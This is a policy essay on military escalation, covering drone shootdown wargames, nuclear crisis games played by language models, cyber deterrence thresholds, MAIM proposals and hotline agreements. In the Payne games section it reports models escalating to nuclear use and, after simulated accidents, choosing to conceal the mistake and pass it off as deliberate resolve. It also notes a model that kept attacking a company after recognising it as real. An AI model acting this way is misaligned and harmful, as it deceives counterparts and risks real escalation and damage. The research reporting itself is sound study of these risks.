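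A tabletop exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, dealt with safety rules for such systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the exercise was set in a crisis six years in the future, in which an American carrier group came to the aid of the Philippines in the South China Sea. Both the United States and China had deployed large numbers of aerial drones, uncrewed ships and small uncrewed submarines. Tom Shugart, the CNAS researcher who convened the exercise, had drafted several sets of rules for the players to try.

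The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart explained that the Americans would give up little, because they would probably program their machines to follow them anyway. But War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) adds that scenario exercises suggest the rules may not work in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could themselves help keep the situation stable.

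These two conclusions are in tension. Rules that protect drones from harassment reduce accidents in normal times, but in a crisis a drone may be useful because one side can shoot it down without killing anyone. The exercise relied on the players' expert judgment and did not compare parallel crises with and without rules, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

### New rungs on the ladder

Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, brings together his games, surveys and historical research. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes the book's claim that uses of drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Bringing down a drone gives leaders an option more serious than a diplomatic protest but less serious than firing on a crew. CNAS similarly describes uncrewed systems as a possible stabilising "half-rung".

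Lin-Greenberg's favourite illustration is the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone. That is plausible, since the Americans could not maintain their cover story once the Soviets held a living pilot, but Khrushchev could still have displayed a drone's wreckage if he had wanted a quarrel.

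The experiments give good reason to think that the new rung exists, at least for American officers. They provide much less evidence about whether two sides that reach it would stop there or escalate further, because each of the shootdown games ended after one response. Katunia never replied, and no team lost a second drone. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought with drones for less than three days before switching to missiles.

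Lin-Greenberg acknowledges much of this. He expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses, and to do so sooner in countries with few drones. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. The book calls the wider problem "moral hazard", since leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations. A longer game could test these expectations, for example by putting teams through ten successive shootdowns and recording when, if ever, they began to strike back.

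Lin-Greenberg's experiments show how people respond to losing a machine. They don't test how people respond to an attack by a machine that nobody ordered to attack. The players knew who had fired the missile, and nothing in the scenario suggested that a machine had chosen the target. MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg asking what crises will look like "when more drones are more autonomous".

### Early games with language models

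Other studies replace the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained on human ratings of its answers.

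The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of language models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed when the scenario did. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 later models in 2025, but those models are now old too.

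### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has run the most detailed games so far. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led opposing nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

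On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into a menu of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven covered diplomatic pressure, sanctions and conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

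The table gives the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given level. A model's game against a copy of itself counts twice, so each model has 14 games.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat to cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
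| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or more in 95 per cent of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, which slightly overstates it. Two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities, so a model could pass 450 without firing anything. Payne mentions three times when a model threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even so, at least one side clearly used nuclear weapons in most of the games.

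Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable next move, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. Credible threats did not guarantee restraint either. The two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

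### Deadlines, concessions and accidents

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, its highest action typically reached about 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, its typical peak was 900 and it won six of eight. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and several were still predicting it just before GPT-5.2 escalated. Calm behaviour in a pre-deployment test may therefore not carry over to other settings.

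The deadline may not explain the whole effect, however, because the scenarios in which Payne set deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the models read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the leaders faced the threat of imprisonment or execution and that all options must be considered. A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading this may be following the prompt fairly closely. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each scenario with and without its deadline would separate them.

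No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding almost automatically lost ground. A large enough lead won the game. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it at the same time, so a state that launched alone did not necessarily lose. Human leaders have usually faced different incentives. Still, the rules did not force any player to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games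 and lost.

The games also included accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would raise the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, which reproduces the intent gap. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and they caused both of the all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

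Some models could have announced that their escalation was a mistake but looked for an advantage in keeping quiet. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 wrote of a chance to appear dangerously unpredictable. These models let a malfunction pass for resolve, whereas the usual worry about autonomous weapons is that a government will order an attack and call it a malfunction. A rival that believed the escalation was deliberate would have had strong reason to strike back.

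### The same models answering single questions

The models seem much more cautious in a different kind of test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country the model advised, sometimes added a sentence or two, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios were about escalation and offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

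Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, and models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

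This result differs from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne's table counts games, and each game offers many chances to cross a threshold. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The difference in counting would then explain only about half of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent.

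The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It almost never chose nuclear use when it answered a single question, with nothing to win and no opponent to respond. In Payne's games with a deadline, it passed the 450 mark every time. Neither result shows how willing the model is to use nuclear weapons in general, so an army that planned to consult such a model would need to test it in conditions close to those in which it would be used.

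The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs of an identical escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who received a non-nuclear recommendation might have received a nuclear threat by asking again. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

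### Reducing escalation with simple changes

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature. They ran Rivera's game from its neutral starting scenario, with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, playing all eight nations. They then tried changes that an official with no technical background could make, running each version ten times.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Making the model write down its private thoughts before acting also reduced the score. It fell by 28 per cent when the instructions were to consider ways to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others, and by 57 per cent when they were to consider ways to de-escalate, in which case nuclear actions disappeared. Adding a short summary of research on escalation had little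 effect.

Elbaum and Panter deliberately chose a weak model, reasoning that it would be harder to control than a better-trained one. The results show that aggressive behaviour in these games is not fixed, though it is not very surprising that a model told to think about de-escalation de-escalates. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a model that conceded everything would have scored very well.

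The calming instructions also went to every nation at once, so no nation could take advantage of a neighbour that had become more cautious, as opponents did to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. A harder test would give the instructions to one side only. Lowering the temperature makes answers more alike but not better, so a model whose most likely answer was a nuclear threat would give that answer more reliably.

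### Why the human and model results are compatible

These experiments changed different variables, so they do not test whether language models are more reckless than people, although the results can seem to show this when read side by side.

| Experiment | Who decided | What the researchers varied | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shootdown games | People with military experience | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | 28 people in seven teams |
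| Officer survey | American military officers | Whether there was a crew, and what happened to the pilot | 158 people |
| Nuclear crisis games | Three language models | The model, its opponent and the scenario, including any deadline | 21 games |
| Nuclear benchmark | Eight language models | The model, the country and the wording | About 380,000 answers |
| Simple interventions | One small language model | Temperature and instructions | Ten runs per version |

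Lin-Greenberg used the same kind of player throughout and varied whether the player had lost a drone or a crewed aircraft. Payne varied the players and the pressure on them, but not whether a destroyed aircraft had a crew. It could be true both that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew and that some language models escalate quickly in a nuclear crisis. Models might even share the officers' restraint over drones, since they learned from human writing, but none of these studies tested this.

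The range of options differed as well. The teams in the shootdown games drafted a reply to one incident for a commander, and nuclear weapons never came up. Payne's models played heads of state in a contest that rewarded the bolder move, and a third of their options were nuclear. If human officers had played under Payne's rules, some of them would surely have escalated too. Without human games under those rules, nobody can say how much of the behaviour comes from the models and how much from the game. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

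The sample sizes in the table are harder to compare than they look, because the 28 people differed in career and temper, while the 380,000 answers came from only eight models. That many answers describe those eight models precisely but are a poor guide to whatever model a government buys next year. In Payne's games, a single game changes a model's percentage by seven points, and the low agreement between repeated runs suggests that a rematch could easily turn out differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

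The results also depend on who played and which country they represented. Military officers advise on the use of force, but elected leaders, who worry more about voters, make the decision. All of Lin-Greenberg's teams represented the United States, which can lose a Predator with little effect on its drone fleet. A country with three drones might respond differently, as might one whose leader had just promised to defend its drones.

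Limited realism weakens all of these studies, but it may bias people and models in different directions. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines can make human players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. If so, their restraint over drones is stronger evidence of how people would act in a real crisis, and their strikes over a lost crew are weaker evidence. Language models may also recognise a test and change their answers because of it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect.

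Governments are more likely to use language models as advisers than as commanders, so the most useful experiment would combine studies of people with studies of models. Teams of officers could face the Katunian missile again, with and without a crew aboard the aircraft, and half the teams would receive a model's recommendation. That would show whether officers would still refuse to go to war over a Predator drone if a model recommended a strike.

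## Proposals to rewrite deterrence commitments

On 23 September 2025, after Russian fighters flew through Estonian airspace, NATO's governing council promised to respond "in the manner, timing, and domain of our choosing". US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said much the same in 1954. Many researchers now want governments to commit to more than this in advance. They propose clearer thresholds, different ways of measuring harm, and responses that officials can begin before ministers meet.

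### The case for vague thresholds

When a state says clearly which actions it will respond to, rivals can infer which ones it will tolerate. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that included Japan and the Philippines but not South Korea. North Korea invaded the South that June. Historians doubt that the speech was decisive, but Acheson's critics spent years blaming him for the invasion.

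A clearly declared threshold can also force a state to act or lose face. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to the US government. Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, and then accepted a Russian plan to remove the weapons. Syria gave up its declared stockpile, which was arguably a better result than air strikes would have achieved, but many people remember the episode as a failed bluff.

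Vague commitments are especially useful where accidents are common. If a government had promised to respond with force to any port closure, an AI agent that accidentally closed one could commit the government to a fight that neither side wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack, and that no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is weak evidence that the threat deters attacks, because few governments would gain anything from blacking out American cities in peacetime.

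Critics reply that vague commitments encourage adversaries to test them. Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers?*, a study of American, British and German policy, accepts that ambiguity preserves a government's discretion. But Eisenmann argues that because cyber operations are fast and hard to see, adversaries often interpret a vague response as hesitation. Open Forum's *Red lines in the grey zone* argues that Russia and China will decide where the line is if Western leaders do not.

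Vague commitments also leave allies to argue in public during an incident. In the same week as the NATO council's statement, President Trump said that NATO countries should shoot down Russian aircraft that entered their airspace. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, warned of an escalation trap.

Supporters of clear commitments and supporters of vague ones both have a point, partly because a government can be vague about where its threshold lies or about what it will do when someone crosses it. Vagueness about the response keeps most of the benefits of vagueness, since a government that has promised only to respond can choose something mild and still keep its word. Vagueness about the threshold does more to invite probing. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank,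 recommends that Western states signal red lines more credibly while still judging incidents case by case. Doing both is hard unless the case-by-case judgement is mainly about the response.

### Publishing clearer thresholds

The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025) calls on states to name the actors, acts and thresholds that concern them, and to publish what they consider a use of force or an armed attack in cyberspace. States would also have to be willing to punish violations. RUSI's *Beyond 'Cyber' in Deterrence* (Hurel and Mott, 29 September 2026) takes a firmer position than Hurel and Mott's first paper. It recommends that governments publicly state clear red lines for cyber activity and coordinate them with allies.

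The main difficulty is that political will seems to matter more than how a commitment is worded. Hurel and Mott compare two countries that suffered serious cyber attacks in 2022. Costa Rica declared a state of emergency after an attack by the Conti ransomware group, but never officially linked the group to Russia. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran, the first time any country had done so over a cyber attack. Albania, a NATO member, also considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. A published threshold might not have changed either country's decision.

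It could still have changed the attackers' decisions, or at least removed the excuse that they had not known. It would also help operators of AI agents, who may have to spell out limits that human hackers learn from experience. If states published lists of systems they consider off limits, such as hospitals and nuclear command networks, laboratories and ministries could put those lists into their agents' instructions. This would take little effort and make inadvertent escalation less likely, though it would not stop every stray agent, since one of Anthropic's models kept attacking a company after recognising it as real.

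A list of actions that would trigger retaliation might seem to permit whatever it leaves out. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review addressed this by saying its examples were not exhaustive, which makes the commitment somewhat vaguer but keeps the listed items clear.

### Defining thresholds by effects

Some proposals would define deterrence thresholds by the harm an attack does, whatever the means, because a port that closes for two days loses the same business whether the cause is a bomb or an AI agent. Such thresholds would cover AI-enabled actions that fall between existing categories, and governments would not have to rewrite their commitments for each new technology.

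The European Union already does something similar for sanctions. It can sanction those behind cyber attacks with a "significant effect" under rules from 2019, which it extended in May 2025 for three more years. The criteria include disruption to essential services, economic loss, and the number of people and countries affected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also ranks incidents by their effects. Its top category includes sustained disruption of essential services that leads to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life.

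Neither scheme defines when harm becomes an armed attack. Siebens and Pytlak note that states have no agreed, transparent test for this, so each victim judges its own harm. A deeper problem is that harm varies mostly in degree, not in kind, so on Schelling's reasoning a limit on it would be hard to maintain. If the limit were $1 billion in damage, for example, states would argue over how to calculate the damage, and nobody could apply the limit until the costs were known.

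The best reply is to set the threshold at effects that differ in kind, such as a death or the loss of a country's ability to detect a missile launch. This threshold would exclude a great deal of expensive disruption, but both sides would know when someone had crossed it.

Thresholds based on effects also miss attackers who have not yet caused any damage. In pre-positioning, a state gets into a system and stays there so that it can sabotage it later. Hurel and Mott cite reports that a Chinese-linked group, Volt Typhoon, did this in American energy, water, transport and communications networks, and that the United States placed tools in Russia's power grid. A government that treats pre-positioning as a threat of force may therefore be condemning its own operations.

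A paper from interface, a Berlin think tank, lists seven "red flags" for irresponsible state-backed cyber operations. They cover both effects, such as physical injury and interference with political processes, and conduct, such as pre-positioning for physical disruption and losing operational control. The last of these would apply to a state that lost control of an AI agent, even if the agent had not harmed anyone. But "irresponsible" is a much milder charge than "armed attack", and a government would still have to decide how to respond.

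### Adding up repeated small attacks

*War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes years of Russian-linked sabotage, hacking and surveillance in Europe. Each act looks manageable, but together they amount to a sustained campaign. NATO accepted in 2021 that cyber activities could add up in this way, but did not explain how to assess their combined effect.

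Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10 units of harm and a rival carries out attacks that each do 2 units. No single attack reaches the threshold, but if the government adds them up, the fifth brings the total to 10, and the rival can no longer stay below the threshold by keeping each attack small.

However, the more attacks a government counts together, the less likely it is to have blamed the right culprit for all of them. Suppose the government blames the rival for all five attacks, and each accusation has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so a government that responds to the total harm would usually punish its rival for at least one attack that somebody else carried out.

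This is less damaging than it looks, because the same numbers imply a 99.8 per cent chance that the rival carried out at least one of the five attacks. The government can be almost certain that the rival attacked, but not that it carried out enough attacks to cross the deterrence threshold. One remedy is to wait until there have been eight attacks, when there is about an 81 per cent chance that the rival carried out at least five, but by then the country has suffered 16 units of harm.

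Attribution errors may not be independent. If investigators trace all five attacks to the same servers and tools, they are making one judgment. In the extreme case, they are either right about all five attacks or wrong about all five, and the chance of being wrong is 30 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent if the errors were independent. Treating attacks as a campaign therefore makes the total more reliable but also makes a complete mistake more likely. AI agents could increase that danger because unrelated groups can use the same model, and their intrusions may look alike.

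The government also has to decide when old harm stops counting. If the total resets every January, a rival can carry out four attacks a year indefinitely and do 40 units of harm in five years without reaching the limit of 10 in any one year. If old harm counts forever, two countries with a long history of hacking each other will always be over the limit.

Even with good evidence and a sensible period for counting harm, the attack that brings the total to the threshold may be trivial, and allies may refuse to fight over an attack that did only 2 units of harm. Milder responses when the total reaches 4, 6 and 8 units would help prepare allies and show the rival that the defender is tracking the total.

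### Taking responsibility for AI systems

When an AI system does damage and nobody can find evidence that it was ordered to, the government behind it can often avoid responsibility. A government could give up that excuse in advance by declaring that it will answer for harm done by AI systems that it operates or that run on computers in its territory. No government appears to have made such a declaration.

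States have accepted a similar rule for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault or intent. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

A declaration on AI would narrow the intent gap in the same way. If a government ministry's AI agent halted operations at a foreign port, the government would owe compensation whether or not it had ordered this, so it would gain less by ordering an attack and calling it a malfunction. It would also have a reason to supervise its contractors, whereas under existing law it can benefit from not supervising them.

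Holding states responsible for AI systems hosted on their territory is much harder to defend. An intelligence service could rent servers in a country with many data centres and leave that country's government to pay for the damage. Under a rule based on hosting alone, the United States might have had to compensate the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign, because an American company hosted the model.

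The two cases could carry different duties. A government would pay for harm done by agents that its ministries and contractors run. It would promise to stop agents that others run on its territory once it knew about them, and to help find the operators. It could stop them through the emergency measures that Baldoni wants companies to have ready, such as suspending an agent or putting it in a safe mode. The declaration would also have to make clear that paying for an accident is not an admission of an attack.

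Secrecy limits these proposals, because a government that will not admit to running an agent cannot pay for the agent's mistakes. A promise to pay would therefore work better for ordinary accidents than for espionage that went wrong.

### Graded and pre-authorised responses

Clear thresholds are little use to a government that has no suitable response when someone crosses them, as Eisenhower found at Quemoy. Hurel and Mott therefore want governments to prepare a range of responses, including diplomatic and economic ones. For each option, officials would ask how the adversary will see it, whether it can happen in time, and what might go wrong. They would then combine the options into long campaigns against particular adversaries. Responses can become less effective with use. For example, publicly blaming a country may affect its foreign policy the first time but less each time after that.

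Hurel and Mott also raise the possibility of covert action or even lethal force against some hackers, after an American official mentioned lethal force at a 2025 meeting in Paris on commercial hacking tools. Threatening lethal force has the same weakness as massive retaliation, because few people would believe a threat to bomb Russia over ransomware.

Some responses must be made before officials have time to meet. Whether officials can authorise such a response in advance depends largely on how much harm it would do if made by mistake. If a mistaken response does *k* times as much harm as leaving a real attack unanswered, responding is worthwhile only when the probability of a real attack is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The values of *k* below are invented.

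| Response | Harm from a mistake (*k*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection and isolate a system | 0.1 | 9% |
| Expel diplomats | 1 | 50% |
| Disrupt the suspected operator's servers abroad | 3 | 75% |
| Launch a missile strike | 19 | 95% |

Blocking a connection is justified even on slight evidence, so software could do it without a minister's approval. Baldoni proposes a similar rule, under which a defensive AI agent could block connections, revoke passwords or redirect traffic almost instantly but would need government approval to enter an adversary's or a third country's systems. NATO applies similar reasoning to intruding drones in its new air defence mission over the Baltic states.

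Attackers could exploit automatic responses. An attacker who knows that a port isolates its cranes at the first sign of intrusion can close the port by faking that sign. It would help to limit how long a system may stay isolated without human approval, and to exempt places such as hospitals, where a mistaken shutdown could kill someone. These safeguards would give a real intruder more time, but that is probably an acceptable tradeoff.

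Attackers can learn from a published menu of responses how a government will respond to each act, and the mildest responses may weaken deterrence, as they do in Baliga and colleagues' model. Governments can reduce this problem by announcing that a menu exists without publishing the response to each act, and by sometimes choosing a harsher option.

### Policy in NATO and Europe in 2025 and 2026

European governments have been more willing to spend money than to declare thresholds. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of this can go on measures such as protecting infrastructure and defending networks. The leaders set no new threshold for cyber attacks or drones, either there or in Ankara a year later. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a report from the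 central European think tank GLOBSEC, still cites NATO's 2022 strategy for the statement that cyber and hybrid operations could reach the level of an armed attack.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review, also from June 2025, proposed a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. The command may give ministers more options, but an adversary could not tell from its existence when they would use them.

The debate outside government has moved faster. GLOBSEC argues that the European Union has enough instruments but needs a doctrine for using them, so that adversaries learn to expect cumulative consequences. CSIS's *Enter Europe’s Cyber Deterrence*, by contrast, finds neither the EU nor NATO equipped for cyber deterrence and proposes a coalition of willing states called the European Cyber Operations Group. Part of the motive is doubt about American help. EU Cyber Direct's *The risk of making offensive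 cyber the new shiny silver bullet* cites reports that the US defence secretary ordered Cyber Command in February 2025 to stop planning offensive operations against Russia.

RUSI's 2026 framework is meant to connect thresholds with the means to enforce them. Each government would assign one body to map its cyber and other tools and settle disputes over their use. Groups of states would prepare joint measures, including sanctions and conditions on access to their markets, and sustain campaigns designed for each adversary.

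Small coalitions are attractive because they don't have to wait for the most reluctant ally. But they can't speak for all of NATO, and an adversary may respond by attacking a country outside the coalition. The framework also leaves the hardest part, agreeing on the red lines, to governments.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a new escalation ladder for the development of AI itself. They expect that great powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival become dominant by building superintelligence alone, where superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want to turn this expectation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

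*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the escalation ladder as running from covert sabotage through open cyber attacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human help.

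MIRI objects that nobody could tell when a rival had reached this point. AI could take over research gradually, so no single step would clearly cross the line, and a foreign government would have to watch from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers can restore a version saved before the damage. Even the cyber attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach.

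Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line drawn in advance. States can clarify their limits through talks, and if talks fail, early sabotage shows a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney makes a similar counterargument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, using Russian drones as an example. Nobody knows exactly what a drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

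This reply is weakest on the lower rungs. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early sabotage sends a message, and also that the threat works even if the victim cannot identify the saboteur. But a corrupted training run can look like a software bug, and a cut cable like careless digging. A victim that does not recognise the sabotage receives no message, and one that recognises it but cannot identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country. The saboteur can solve both problems by admitting responsibility, but that gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

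Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The figures are guesses, but they show where people disagree.

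In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think carefully designed deterrence might be better than an unrestrained race, though they count preventive war among the dangers of the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. MIRI would keep the threats but set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which foreign governments can observe more easily. States would then have to threaten projects long before they became dangerous, and give up some of the benefits of advanced AI themselves.

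## Rules of encounter, hotlines and incident notification

Governments can also lower the risk of escalation without changing what they threaten. They can agree on how their ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and keep a line open for explaining accidents. Diplomats call such practices confidence-building measures. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create the newest one, an AI incident channel, which is a standing line for warnings and questions about specific events. The older agreements give a fair idea of what this channel will need.

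### The hotline and nuclear notification

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. They used a teletype rather than a telephone because text is harder to misunderstand than speech and gives leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before the line was needed in a crisis.

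Leaders first relied on the hotline during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, and a US carrier sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and the Soviet navy was close enough to check. A hotline message in December 1979 was much harder to trust. Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan at its government's request, but the troops had killed the Afghan leader, and Carter publicly called the claim false.

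In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union supplemented their hotline with the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. It requires each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless. Each government must report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems too, so if Russia found a foreign AI agent in its early-warning network and feared it could lead to nuclear war, it would already have to tell Washington. The United States and China have no published agreement of this kind.

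A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the announcement never reached the Russian radar crews. When the rocket went up in January 1995, the crews reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase.

Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have exchanged routine notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. In 2013 the two governments extended this link to cyber incidents. They also set up a telephone line between senior officials and regular exchanges between their computer emergency teams.

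The Obama administration used the 2013 link with Russia on 31 October 2016, a week before the presidential election, to warn Russia against interfering with the vote. By then WikiLeaks had been publishing stolen Democratic emails for months. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason. The link was meant for incidents that neither government wanted, but the administration was using it to ask Russia to stop something deliberate.

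### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies agreed on rules for such encounters in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the agreement, a ship may not simulate an attack by aiming its weapons at a passing ship, launch objects towards it, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must take great care when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so officers must judge how close is safe.

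Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints, usually without publicity. This let a captain's bad behaviour stay a naval matter. The meetings continued even after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The rules did not stop every deliberate provocation. In 1984, the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares at an American frigate and hit it. In 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The Americans said they had a right of passage there, and rules about safe manoeuvring could not settle that dispute. In April 2016, Russian bombers made mock attack runs within about 10 metres of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

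### American and Chinese rules, and unanswered calls

American and Chinese forces got comparable rules much later. A 2014 memorandum covers encounters between ships, and a 2015 annex covers encounters between aircraft. Both are voluntary. Another 2015 annex describes how the two militaries should use their telephone link in a crisis.

Dangerous encounters continued. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

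Calls between the United States and China have also failed when the equipment worked, because Chinese officials did not want to talk or had no instructions about what to say. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin would not speak to President Clinton for a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, and for hours the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to answer the telephone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

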